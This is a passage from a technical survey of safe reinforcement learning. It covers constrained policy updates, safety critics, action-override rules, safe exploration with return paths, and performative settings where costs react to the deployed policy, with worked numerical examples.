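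The experiments used ordinary deep learning algorithms and started from random policies. On the grid, over 20 random seeds, the method respected the limit better than the Lyapunov method but earned somewhat less reward. In three simulated robot tasks, over 10 seeds, it stayed within the limit through most of training, except when combined with PPO on a circle task. There, some runs ended with good safe policies, while others got stuck with unsafe ones. As Satija and colleagues point out, a learner that starts without knowing what is safe has to learn this by exploring, so some early violations are unavoidable.

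### Returning to the limit after a violation

Estimation errors and random starting policies sometimes put a learner's cost above the limit. CPO's update may then have no solution. For example, if the current cost is 40, the limit is 25 and the largest permitted step can bring the cost down only to 37, no nearby policy satisfies the constraint. When this happens, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

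*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the update so that it always has a solution. It allows the predicted cost to exceed the limit but penalises each unit of excess by σ. If the original problem has a solution and σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution.

With a large enough σ, the idealised version of their algorithm never increases the violation from one update to the next, and once a policy is safe, its successors stay safe. As with CPO, this version adds the worst-case prediction error to the cost and would take very small steps. The practical version uses a KL limit instead and again has only a worst-case bound on violations. Sun and colleagues report better reward and constraint satisfaction than the baselines in most of their tasks. The designer still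 has to choose σ without knowing the optimal multiplier.

Belouadah and colleagues keep the Lagrangian method and try to remove its lag. The shortest step that returns a policy to the limit is about v/m long, where v is the violation and m is the steepness of the cost as a function of the policy's parameters. If v = 2, the step should be 0.5 long where m = 4, but 4 long where m = 0.5. In an ordinary Lagrangian update, the multiplier moves the policy by an amount proportional to m, so the update overshoots where the cost is steep and corrects too slowly where it is flat.

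The CSPO method adds a term κv/m² to the multiplier while the policy is over the limit, where κ is the fraction of the violation that the designer wants to remove in one step. This corrects the length of the step and takes effect immediately. The term is zero when the policy is safe, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem.

As before, the one-decision robot has a reward of 0.4 + 0.6p, a limit of p = 0.3 and a multiplier step size of 0.1. If we set κ = 1 and find the best p in each round, the extra term gives p = 0.9 − λ. The multiplier then rises towards 0.6 and p falls towards 0.3, both without oscillating. The learner now converges to the right policy, whereas before only the average of its policies was right. But the violation shrinks by only a tenth each round. After ten rounds, p is still about 0.51, and every policy along the way is over the limit, so faster recovery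 does not guarantee safety during training.

Belouadah and colleagues introduce separate measures of how long a learner takes to return to the limit, how much reward it keeps while doing so, and how often it breaks the limit during training. They report that their method recovers faster than other Lagrangian and penalty methods on navigation and locomotion benchmarks, with little loss of reward.

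### Safety at any stopping time

An algorithm is anytime safe if its current policy meets the limit whenever the designer stops training. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this requirement into the update. Let θ be the policy's parameters, g(θ) = C(π) − d the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit, and Δ the change in θ. The update improves the reward as far as it can subject to

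κg(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + |Δ|²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where h is a step size and κ is a number between 0 and 1.

The middle term is the predicted change in cost. The last term covers the error in that prediction if h is small enough for the curvature of g. The true excess after the update is then at most (1 − κ) times the old one. With κ = 0.1, a policy 10 units below the limit stays at least 9 units below it after one update. A policy 10 units above the limit falls to at most 9 units above it, provided some Δ satisfies the condition. Unlike CPO's check, this condition becomes stricter as the step gets longer, so it needs no separate limit on KL divergence.

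The guarantee assumes exact values of g and its gradient, but the learner has to estimate both from runs. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to keep a safe policy safe with a chosen probability. By their bound, about 92,000 runs are enough to estimate the cost of one long-running policy to within 1 unit with 99% confidence, if costs are at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99. The number of runs needed to estimate the gradient also grows with the number of parameters, which is a serious obstacle for neural networks.

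The confidence applies to each update separately. If each of 1,000 updates had exactly a 1% chance of producing an unsafe policy, we would expect about ten unsafe policies. But reducing the chance of a bad cost estimate from 1% to 0.001% takes only 2.5 times as many runs.

Their follow-up, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), reuses runs from earlier policies so that each update needs fewer new ones. It also handles several constraints at once, and gives a number of runs sufficient to bring a slightly unsafe policy back within its limits with a chosen probability. The algorithm converges to points where, to first order, no small change improves the reward without breaking a limit, but such a point may be far from the best policy. Mestres and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods at navigation and at balancing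 a pole on a cart, both much smaller problems than the simulated robots used to test CPO.

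## Overriding unsafe actions during learning

The methods above check each new policy before it runs. A learner can instead check each action just before taking it. Its policy proposes an action, and an override rule either accepts it or substitutes another. The policy can then be poor, or even random, as long as the rule catches its dangerous proposals.

### Which policy acts next

Suppose the robot is back at the workshop door, and driving fast inside causes an accident. The learner's current policy would drive fast inside half the time. A backup policy, which takes over when the rule rejects an action, would head for the nearest exit and have an accident 5% of the time. The best policy would drive slowly and never have one. So the risk of entering is 50%, 5% or 0%, depending on which policy controls the robot after it enters.

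The safest possible policy has the lowest risk by definition, so a rule based on it accepts every action that the other two rules would accept. This rule can accept actions that are too risky unless the learner can carry out that policy. If the permitted risk is 2%, the rule lets the robot enter, but the safest policy available inside is the backup, which has a 5% risk. If the dynamics are known, a planner can avoid this error by computing the safest possible policy and using it as the backup.

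A rule based on the current policy is too cautious while that policy is still bad. If the permitted risk is 10%, the rule keeps the robot out even though the backup could get it through with a risk of 5%. The risk estimate can also become outdated. If the policy drove fast 5% of the time when the learner estimated the risk, and an update raises this to 50%, the rule still uses the estimate based on 5% and can allow actions that violate the constraint.

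With a backup policy, safety no longer depends on what the learner does next, provided the rule accepts an action only if the backup is certain to stay safe afterwards. The next state is then in the backup's feasible region, so the backup can take over at any time. The rule's only possible error is to reject an action that a better backup might have allowed.

That changes if the rule permits small risks, because the rule counts only one departure from the backup at a time. Suppose an action causes an accident with probability 5% and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, and the backup is perfectly safe from there. A rule that permits a 5% risk accepts this action every time, and after 50 repetitions the probability of an accident is 92%. A rule that used an accurate estimate for the current policy would include the repetitions and reject the action.

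### Training a safety critic

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, a method that estimates the risk from experience. SQRL trains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the constraint decay function for each action in a given state. The estimate depends on the action the policy takes in the next state. The learner samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and picks one of the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one.

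The critic's risk estimates depend on which policy chooses the next action, a′. Early in training the policy is close to random, so a critic trained on all the data would assign a high risk even to cautious actions, because reckless ones followed them. The critic is therefore trained on the policy as filtered by the critic itself. In the workshop, the filter removes fast driving, so the filtered policy is safe inside and the critic can learn that entering is safe too.

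This makes the definition circular. The critic determines how the filtered policy behaves, and that behavior determines the correct values for the critic. If the critic underestimates the risk of fast driving, the filter allows it, and the learner has to cause accidents to discover the mistake. An overestimate may last longer, because a robot that never enters collects no data that would correct the critic's estimate of the risk of entering.

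SQRL trains in two phases. The learner first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and tries actions just below the threshold to find the safety boundary. It then learns a harder task with the filter in place. In the published pseudocode, the second phase updates the policy but not the critic, so the critic's estimates describe the filtered policies of the first phase and may become inaccurate as the policy changes.

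Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted failure probability within the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact for every state and action already experienced, and that the first phase covered everything the learner encounters in the second. These two assumptions largely exclude the problem of staleness. The proof also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above some minimum. Srinivasan and colleagues say that they need these assumptions for the analysis and did not impose them in the experiments.

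In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, SQRL fell in about 1% of the time during the second phase. It took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and ordinary SAC without a safety critic fell about three times as often. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped it less often than any other method, but SAC got better at rotating it.

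### Separate policies for the task and for recovery

Whereas SQRL uses one policy both to earn reward and to avoid risk, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate policy for each. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward. When the safety critic's risk estimate for a proposed action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is also learned, and is trained to choose the actions with the lowest estimated risk. The critic learns from the combined behaviour of the two policies, since neither acts alone.

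Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, these violations came from placing the robot in various spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL also relabels the stored experience, pairing the action the task policy proposed with the outcome that actually followed. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward and the recovery policy turns left instead. If the learner stored the left turn with its outcome, the task policy would never learn the result of proposing to drive forward, and might keep proposing it. In a task where a robot arm had to extract a block without toppling others, the learner rarely succeeded without this relabelling.

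Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations, after adding 1 to both numbers. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and about three times as high on the physical robot, where they ran each method three times. The same score can reflect different numbers of violations, since 99 successes with 9 violations and 9 successes with none both score 10. But they also report that Recovery RL had fewer violations than the other methods at a similar rate of success.

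In the block task, removing the training on recorded violations lowered performance much more than stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task. A stale critic therefore did less harm than an untrained one, at least in this task. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, but not with fewer.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. Either the switch came too late or the recovery policy could not return the robot to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same switch could be used to call a human supervisor, though that would help only if the human had time to act. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

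### Policies that rely on being overridden

A policy trained under overrides may be unsafe without them. For example, the car approaching a wall receives a reward of half the distance it covers at each step. At distance 3 and speed 2, holding its speed would lead to a crash, so the rule makes it brake. With relabelling, proposing to hold speed has the same outcome as proposing to brake, with a total reward of 0.95 when γ = 0.9. Training therefore doesn't favour braking, and the car may crash if an engineer later removes the rule.

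One option is to keep the override rule in place after training. This works if the rule can run wherever the policy does, but Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that some rules need resources available only during training, such as heavy computation for planning. SQRL adds the estimated risk of proposed actions, weighted by a multiplier, to the policy's objective. This discourages the policy from proposing dangerous actions, but SQRL's theorem covers only the filtered policy.

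Wagener and colleagues instead penalise the learner for being overridden. Their method, SAILR, starts from a backup policy and an estimate of each action's risk if the backup takes over afterwards. It overrides a proposed action when this risk exceeds that of the backup's choice by more than a threshold τ. In a dangerous state where even the backup's action carries a 15% risk, a fixed limit of 10% would reject that action, while SAILR accepts any action that is no riskier.

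Each accepted action adds at most τ to the backup policy's risk, and each override adds nothing on average. By the performance-difference identity, the discounted failure probability during training is therefore at most the backup policy's plus τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a threshold of τ = 0.001 can raise the failure probability by as much as 0.1.

After an override, the backup steers the system to safety, but the learner's record of the run ends at the override with a reward of −1. For the car at distance 3 and speed 2, proposing to hold earns −1 and proposing to brake earns 0.95. Any standard algorithm can learn from these records, with no multiplier to adjust.

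Suppose the learned policy falls short of the best possible total in this modified problem by at most ε, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, with τ = 0 and exact risk estimates, Wagener and colleagues' guarantee for the policy running without the override rule is:

- its failure probability is at most the backup's plus ε
- its reward is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below that of any chosen comparison policy, where P is the probability that the rule would override the comparison policy.

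The first bound holds because the policy behaves identically with and without the rule until the first override, so only runs with an override can become more dangerous when the rule is removed. The policy scores at least 1 less when it is overridden than if it had chosen the backup's action itself, so a policy within ε of the best has a discounted override probability of at most ε.

This answers the objection in principle, but the learner must be very accurate. With γ = 0.99, total reward can reach 100. If the best policy earns 100 and the learned policy earns 99, then ε = 1, and the bound does not rule out failure every time. Keeping the added risk to 1% requires ε = 0.01, one ten-thousandth of the maximum total reward. A larger penalty would loosen this requirement, since the override probability is at most ε divided by the penalty.

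The second bound accounts for what the learner never observes. The permitted loss is 2% of the reward if the rule would override the best policy in 1% of runs, and the whole reward if it would do so in half of all runs.

SAILR's assumptions are mild. Failures must be permanent and earn no reward, and the backup policy must be safe with high probability from the starting state. The backup doesn't have to be safe from every state or earn any reward. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR with PPO had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as the baselines, and its final policies were safe without the override rule.

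### Keeping a way back

In unfamiliar states, a learner's only backup policy may be to return to a state it knows. Most theories of exploration assume that every state can be reached from every other, so a return is always possible. This assumption fails when a mistake is permanent, such as crashing a helicopter.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return home. Suppose someone recalls the learner at a random moment. An exploring policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the learner home with probability at least δ, averaged over chance events and the learner's uncertainty about the dynamics.

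The safety requirement has to apply to whole policies. In one example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. The first meets a safety level of 0.8, but the second is certain to end in a state with no exit. A list of permitted states and actions cannot allow the first policy and exclude the second, because safety also depends on how often a policy visits a state.

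Uncertainty about the dynamics creates two further problems. First, the learner may know that a return path exists but not which direction to take, as when the way home is equally likely to be up or left. Second, averaging the possible dynamics can overstate the chance of getting home. Suppose the bridge home is either permanently open or permanently closed, with probability 50% each. In the averaged model, every attempt to cross succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home, when its real chance is 50%.

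Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter requirement that is easier to check. They use the averaged dynamics but subtract a correction at each step. The correction is the average amount by which each transition probability falls below its mean, summed over the possible next states. The method is safe but can be very cautious. For the bridge, the correction is 0.5 per attempt, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the chance of return, even though that chance is 0.5.

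The problem then splits into two standard ones. The learner first finds the best return policy and a lower bound on its chance of success from each state. It then finds the exploring policy with the highest reward, including a bonus for unfamiliar transitions, subject to a limit on the expected total of these bounds and corrections. The bounds no longer depend on the exploring policy, so this is a fixed-cost constraint, and the learner can solve the second problem with the linear program over occupancy measures. It updates its beliefs after every step and solves both problems again.

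The method handled grids of up to 50 × 100 squares. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, it explored better than methods with no safety requirement. Avoiding traps can therefore make exploration faster as well as safer, because a stuck robot stops learning.

### Expanding a certified region

An exploring agent needs safe terrain along its route as well as a way to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests the two requirements separately on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target and stopped exploring. With only the return requirement, the planner treated every location as reachable, including those in a crater. The full method, which uses both requirements, covered over 80% of the area the rover could safely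 reach.

SNO-MDP, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020), also pursues reward. It assumes that each action has a fixed outcome that the learner knows in advance, but that the learner doesn't know the reward or safety of unvisited states. The learner also has a set of starting states known to be safe. Reward and safety must vary smoothly across states so that a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values with a margin of error, can estimate them at states near those already visited.

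SNO-MDP certifies a new state if it passes three tests:

1. Its safety is above the limit even in the worst plausible case. If a certified spot is at least 6 units above the limit and safety changes by at most 2 units per metre, every spot within 3 metres passes.
2. The learner can reach it in one step from the certified region.
3. The learner can get back to the certified region through states that pass the first test.

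The learner first expands this region by visiting certified states that might allow further expansion, choosing those where its estimate of safety is least certain. Once it has settled which states are safe, it maximises reward inside the region, using optimistic estimates of uncertain rewards so that it visits the states that might offer them. The third test can use the best possible policy here because the learner can compute the return path and follow it.

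Mapping the whole safe area wastes time if the best rewards are close by. An early-stopping check assigns the lowest plausible reward to states inside the known safe region and the highest plausible reward to states outside it that may be safe. If the best plan under these rewards stays inside the region, the learner stops expanding it. A practical variant also accounts for how likely each outside state is to be safe.

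Wachi and Sui prove that, with a chosen probability, every state the learner visits is safe. After a limited number of steps, its policy is also close to the best one in the area it could safely explore. The second result covers the basic early-stopping check but not the practical variant. They tested the algorithm on a 40 × 30 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. The rewards are shares of what a rover could earn if it knew the terrain and the rewards in advance:

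| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping | 0.78 |
| Earlier method that seeks reward while expanding | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, no early stopping | 0.49 |
| The 2016 method, which ignores reward | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action, so the methods can be compared only by reward. The experiment also does not directly test the safety theorem, because the researchers used a fixed margin of error of about 1.4 standard deviations, while the margin in the proof grows. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below its mean about 8% of the time.

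### Shields and sampled dynamics

A formal shield is an override rule that engineers derive from a model before learning starts. They write the safety requirement in a formal language and compute the maximum feasible region for it. The shield then blocks every action that might take the system outside that region. The safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that earlier shielding methods assume approximate knowledge of the dynamics or exact knowledge of the constraints, which is hard to supply when the learner sees only camera images.

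Work since then has tried to reduce how much the designer must know. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows random transitions with unknown probabilities and requires every step to be safe. To avoid dead ends, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and permits only actions whose possible next states all appear safe. The total reward lost to learning grows with the square root of the number of runs, apart from logarithmic factors.

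The algorithm needs one safe plan to start from and must know which states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues argue that the second requirement is unavoidable. If the algorithm wrongly believes that an action can lead to an unsafe state, it never tries that action, which may be the best one. If it doesn't know that an action can lead to an unsafe state, it may take that action and end up there.

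In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that methods that use a finite table of states have strong guarantees but scale poorly to continuous problems. Predictive controllers can handle continuous systems but must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

SBSRL checks whole policies before each run instead of overriding single actions. It draws many versions of the dynamics that fit the data so far and looks for a policy that meets a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. If one version is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe in reality. SBSRL also requires each run to be informative, so the learner departs from the most rewarding policy only when running that policy would provide too little information. The cost limit applies only to expected cost.

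The guarantee requires a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe by some margin under every version of the dynamics within that bound. It may also require an enormous number of samples. For 99% confidence, it requires roughly 4.6 e^(kn) samples, where n is the number of state variables and k depends on the error bound and the precision required. If k is 2.5, four state variables require about 100,000 samples and eight require over 2 billion.

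Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots, and for larger problems they replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks. The proof doesn't cover the use of fewer samples or neural networks.

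## Costs and dynamics that react to the deployed policy

The algorithms above assume that the surroundings stay the same when the policy changes, which is false when people learn how a machine behaves and adapt to it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better in the records. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully and other drivers know it, they may cut in front of the cars or refuse to give way, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. Drivers have reportedly bullied timid autonomous cars in this way. The cost measured on careful days is therefore a poor estimate of the cost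 of deploying a policy that is always careful.

### Stable and optimal policies

Performative reinforcement learning deals with environments that change in response to the deployed policy. The name comes from performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it describes. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the framework. Deploying a policy π produces an environment with reward function r_π and transition probabilities P_π, so the value of any policy depends on which environment it runs in. Let R(π′; π) be the expected total reward of π′ in the environment that π produces. Then:

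- π is performatively stable if it maximises R(π′; π) over all π′, with the environment held fixed
- π is performatively optimal if it maximises R(π′; π′) over all π′, so that each candidate runs in the environment it would produce itself.

A stable policy is the best one for the data collected under it, so the learner has no reason to retrain. Another policy may still earn more by producing a better environment. An example by Mandal and colleagues has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the policy picks *a* with probability θ, then *a* earns 0.5 − εθ and *b* earns 0.5 + εθ, for some ε between 0 and 0.25. Action *b* is better whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy always picks *b* and earns 0.5 per step. A policy that picks *a* with probability 0.25 earns 0.5 + ε/8, because sometimes picking *a* raises the reward for *b*.

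These definitions contain no cost limit. To add one, let C(π′; π) be the expected total cost of π′ in the environment that π produces. The policies that look safe from inside that environment form the set

S(π) = { π′ : C(π′; π) ≤ d }.

For any given π, this is an ordinary fixed-cost constraint, but a deployed policy is safe only if it belongs to its own set, meaning C(π; π) ≤ d. A constrained stable policy belongs to its own set and earns the most reward of all the policies in it. A constrained optimal policy earns the most reward of all the policies that belong to their own sets, with each policy evaluated in its own environment. Both are safe once the environment has finished reacting. The same definitions apply when the limit d_π depends on the policy.

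### Refitting the cost after each deployment

The obvious way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining. The learner deploys a policy, measures the resulting costs and rewards, finds the best policy for those measurements, and repeats the process with the new policy.

Suppose the delivery robot goes fast with probability p, its reward rises with p, and pedestrians grow careless around robots that they see often at speed. Each fast trip then costs c(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The expected cost, p(0.2 + 0.6p), may not exceed 0.2. After each deployment the learner measures c(p), treats it as fixed, and picks the highest probability that seems safe, which is 0.2/c(p). Starting from p = 0.2, this gives:

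| Deployment | p | Cost of a fast trip, as assumed | Cost of a fast trip, after people react | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | – | 0.320 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.320 | 0.575 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.348 | 0.575 | 0.409 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.489 | 0.409 | 0.494 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0.405 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.212 |

The process settles at p = 0.434, where the assumed and actual costs agree and the expected cost is exactly 0.2. This policy is stable and optimal. Before then, alternate deployments break the limit, the first by 80%, because each increase in p relies on a cost that was measured when the robot was slower and is therefore too low.

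The slope of the update determines whether the process settles. If p is slightly above its final value, the next p will be below it, by an amount equal to the error times the slope of 0.2/c(p). At the fixed point this slope is

−p c′(p) / c(p),

where c′ is the slope of c. Apart from the sign, this is the percentage by which a fast trip's cost rises when p rises by 1%. Here it is 0.57, so each error is a little over half the previous one, on the opposite side.

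If a fast trip instead costs 0.05 + 1.6p², the fixed point is p = 0.479 and the slope there is −1.76, so small errors grow. From p = 0.2, the learner moves to p = 1 and then alternates between 0.121 and 1. At p = 1, the expected cost is 1.65, more than eight times the limit. Averaging doesn't solve this problem as it did for the oscillating multiplier. A robot that goes fast with the average probability, 0.56, has an expected cost of 0.31, which is still above the limit, because the cost of a trip also depends on that average.

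Retraining is much safer when people react in the opposite direction. In an earlier example, pedestrians kept clear of robots known for speed, so a fast trip cost 1 − p, where p is the probability of going fast, and the limit on expected cost was 0.09. From p = 0.05, retraining gives 0.095, then 0.0994, and approaches 0.1 from below. It never breaks the limit, because each update uses a cost measured when the robots went fast less often, which overestimates the cost of a fast trip under the new policy. But p = 0.1 is far from optimal. Always going fast is also stable, does no harm and earns the most reward, though retraining reaches it only from a starting point above 0.9. A learner that takes small steps from a cautious start could not get there safely, because the policies in between break the limit.

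### When repeated retraining settles

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the environment reacts gradually and the learner adds a regulariser, a term that favours spreading time evenly. They scale the occupancy measure x so that it adds up to 1/(1 − γ). In each round the learner maximises

Σ x r − (w/2) Σ x²

subject to the flow equations for the current transition probabilities, where w is the regulariser's weight. The sensitivities ε_r and ε_p bound how much the rewards and transition probabilities can change per unit change in x. For S states, let

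μ = 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (w (1 − γ)⁴).

If μ is below 1, the occupancy measure comes within δ of a stable one after 2 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ))) / (1 − μ) rounds. The corresponding policy is stable for the regularised objective but only approximately stable for the original one.

Because the flow equations change from round to round, Mandal and colleagues study the dual problem. They show that the dual solution moves closer to a fixed point each round, then translate the result back into occupancy measures.

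A large enough w always satisfies the condition, but the required weight can be so large that the reward has almost no effect. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0.001, w must exceed about 266,000. At that weight, rewards between 0 and 1 can shift the occupancy measure, which sums to 10, by less than 0.00003 from the most evenly spread one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller weights may work in practice.

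*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to large state spaces in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in D known features. The bounds depend on D instead of the number of states. Increasing w is no longer enough, because the transitions' sensitivity must also stay below a fixed threshold.

A regulariser can also fail to stabilise a cost limit that reacts to the policy. Suppose the robot with cost 0.05 + 1.6p² has a regulariser so strong that it picks the permitted probability closest to an even split. From p = 0.2, every probability seems safe, so it picks 0.5, which has an expected cost of 0.225 and breaks the limit. The refitted cost then permits at most 0.444, so the robot picks that. At 0.444 the cost falls enough to permit 0.5 again, so the robot keeps alternating between the two and breaks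 the limit every time it returns to 0.5.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, explain why. They study single decisions instead of Markov decision processes, but let both the objective and the limits react. In the simplest case, with one variable y, a fixed loss to minimise and a limit y ≤ ξ(y), retraining converges if

√(M/m) × ε_g < 1,

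where ε_g is the most that the limit ξ can change per unit change in y, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. A quadratic regulariser raises m and M by the same amount. This brings their ratio closer to 1 but never below it, so it cannot make up for an ε_g of 1 or more.

The condition is tight when only the limit reacts. Suppose the learner minimises y² subject to y ≥ θy₀, where y₀ is the previous decision and both θ and the first decision are positive. Each round multiplies the decision by θ. If θ is below 1, the decisions shrink towards the optimum at zero, and each satisfies the limit it produces. If θ is above 1, the decisions grow indefinitely, and each falls below the limit it produces.

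The first robot fits this form if we write its limit as p ≤ 0.2/c(p) and give it the loss (1 − p)², which also favours going fast. The slope of the limit has magnitude 3 at p = 0, so the condition does not hold over the full range of p. Retraining still converges because, after the first deployment, p stays between 0.348 and 0.625, where the magnitude of the slope is at most 0.72.

Wang and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal decisions. The bound is small when reactions are weak, but for this robot it exceeds 3, which is uninformative because two values of p can differ by at most 1. In simulations of parking charges, based on 10,224 records from a San Francisco street, drivers shortened their stay as prices rose. The constraint was a limit on the total time that cars occupied the spaces. Retraining converged within a few rounds when drivers reacted weakly and diverged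 when they reacted strongly.

### Which environment the limit refers to

Some later papers claim that their methods respect limits that react to the decision throughout the search, but these methods check each new decision in the environment produced by the previous one. In *Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace full retraining with a gradient step, then move to the nearest decision that the current limit permits. They say this keeps every decision feasible. For the robot at p = 0.2, the measured cost permits any probability up to 0.625, so the method could step to 0.5. After people react, the expected cost there is 0.25, above the limit of 0.2.

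Smaller steps would reduce this error, but the convergence theorem for reacting limits rules out very small ones. If the limit moves more than the decision between rounds, moving back to the permitted set can undo the progress of the gradient step.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) considers chance constraints, again for single decisions. The learner draws N samples from the environment that its current decision x produces, picks the best decision y that meets the requirement in all of them, deploys y, and repeats. With one decision variable and a convex problem, 90 samples are enough to keep the failure rate of y at 5% or less with 99% confidence, but only in the environment that x produces, which may differ from the one y produces once deployed.

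Zhu and Han assume that any decision's failure probability differs between two environments by at most L times the distance between the decisions that produced them. The failure rate of y in the environment it produces is therefore at most 5% + L|y − x|. With L = 0.5 and a step of 0.2, it could be as high as 15%. The excess over 5% vanishes as the steps shrink, and Zhu and Han prove that they do shrink if the best response changes by less than the decision that caused it. The number of samples must also grow from round to round, but only logarithmically.

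In *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026) adjust a control input and the Lagrange multipliers together, using live measurements. Their example is a power grid with devices that respond to prices. The main theorem bounds the long-run average squared distance from a stable point, with separate terms for randomness, measurement error, changes over time, and misestimating how large the multipliers can get. It does not bound the constraint violation at each step. The stable point can also violate the constraint, because the method subtracts (η/2)λ² from the Lagrangian for each multiplier λ. At a stable point with a positive multiplier, the constraint function therefore equals ηλ instead of zero.

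These methods all look for stable decisions. Yan and Cao (2023) instead look for optimal decisions in *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, using a primal-dual method that tolerates errors in the estimated gradient. They study prediction, where the learner has no sequence of states to plan through.

### Reaching the optimum, or settling for less

Two recent results go beyond regularised retraining in Markov decision processes, though neither includes a cost limit.

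*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that reaches a performatively optimal policy. Retraining omits the part of the gradient that comes from the policy's effect on the environment. This part is large for the first robot. At p = 0.434, a fast trip has a cost of 0.46, but expected cost rises by c + p c′ = 0.72 per unit increase in p, because increasing p also raises the cost of every other fast trip.

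Chen and Huang estimate the full gradient by comparing the total reward of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. They then move towards the policy that would gain most if the gradient stayed the same. They prove that a policy is optimal when no small change improves it, provided the regulariser is strong enough relative to the environment's reaction. They also assume that the environment reacts smoothly and that every policy spends some minimum share of time in every state.

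This approach would be awkward to use with a safety requirement because each comparison involves deploying trial policies and waiting for the environment to react. It also searches only policies that give every action at least a minimum probability, so it can't exclude a dangerous action altogether.

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies what a learner can achieve when the environment may react abruptly. A small change in policy can make an opponent switch strategies, so no bound on the environment's sensitivity to the policy holds. The learner therefore deploys a mixture, drawing one policy at random for each run. The mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would earn more reward on average than the mixture does in the environments that the drawn policies produce. Local stability compares actions in the same way but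 weights each state by how often the drawn policy visits it, not by how often the alternative would. CPO likewise uses the current policy's state visits in place of the new policy's when it predicts the new policy's cost.

An algorithm can approach local stability without any assumption about how the environment reacts. In each state, it shifts probability towards the actions that have done best so far, and the gap from local stability shrinks as 1/√T after T deployments. However, Mandal constructs a process in which a mixture is exactly locally stable while every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. A mixture can be locally stable even when a better plan exists, if that plan leads through states that the deployed policies rarely visit.

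Global stability is possible only up to a margin that depends on ε_P, which measures how much policies can change the transition probabilities. The guaranteed margin is of order γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this expression equals 9, while total reward is at most 10. Mandal also proves that no algorithm that learns only from runs of its own policies can achieve a margin smaller than order γε_P/(1 − γ), which is 0.09 for the same values.

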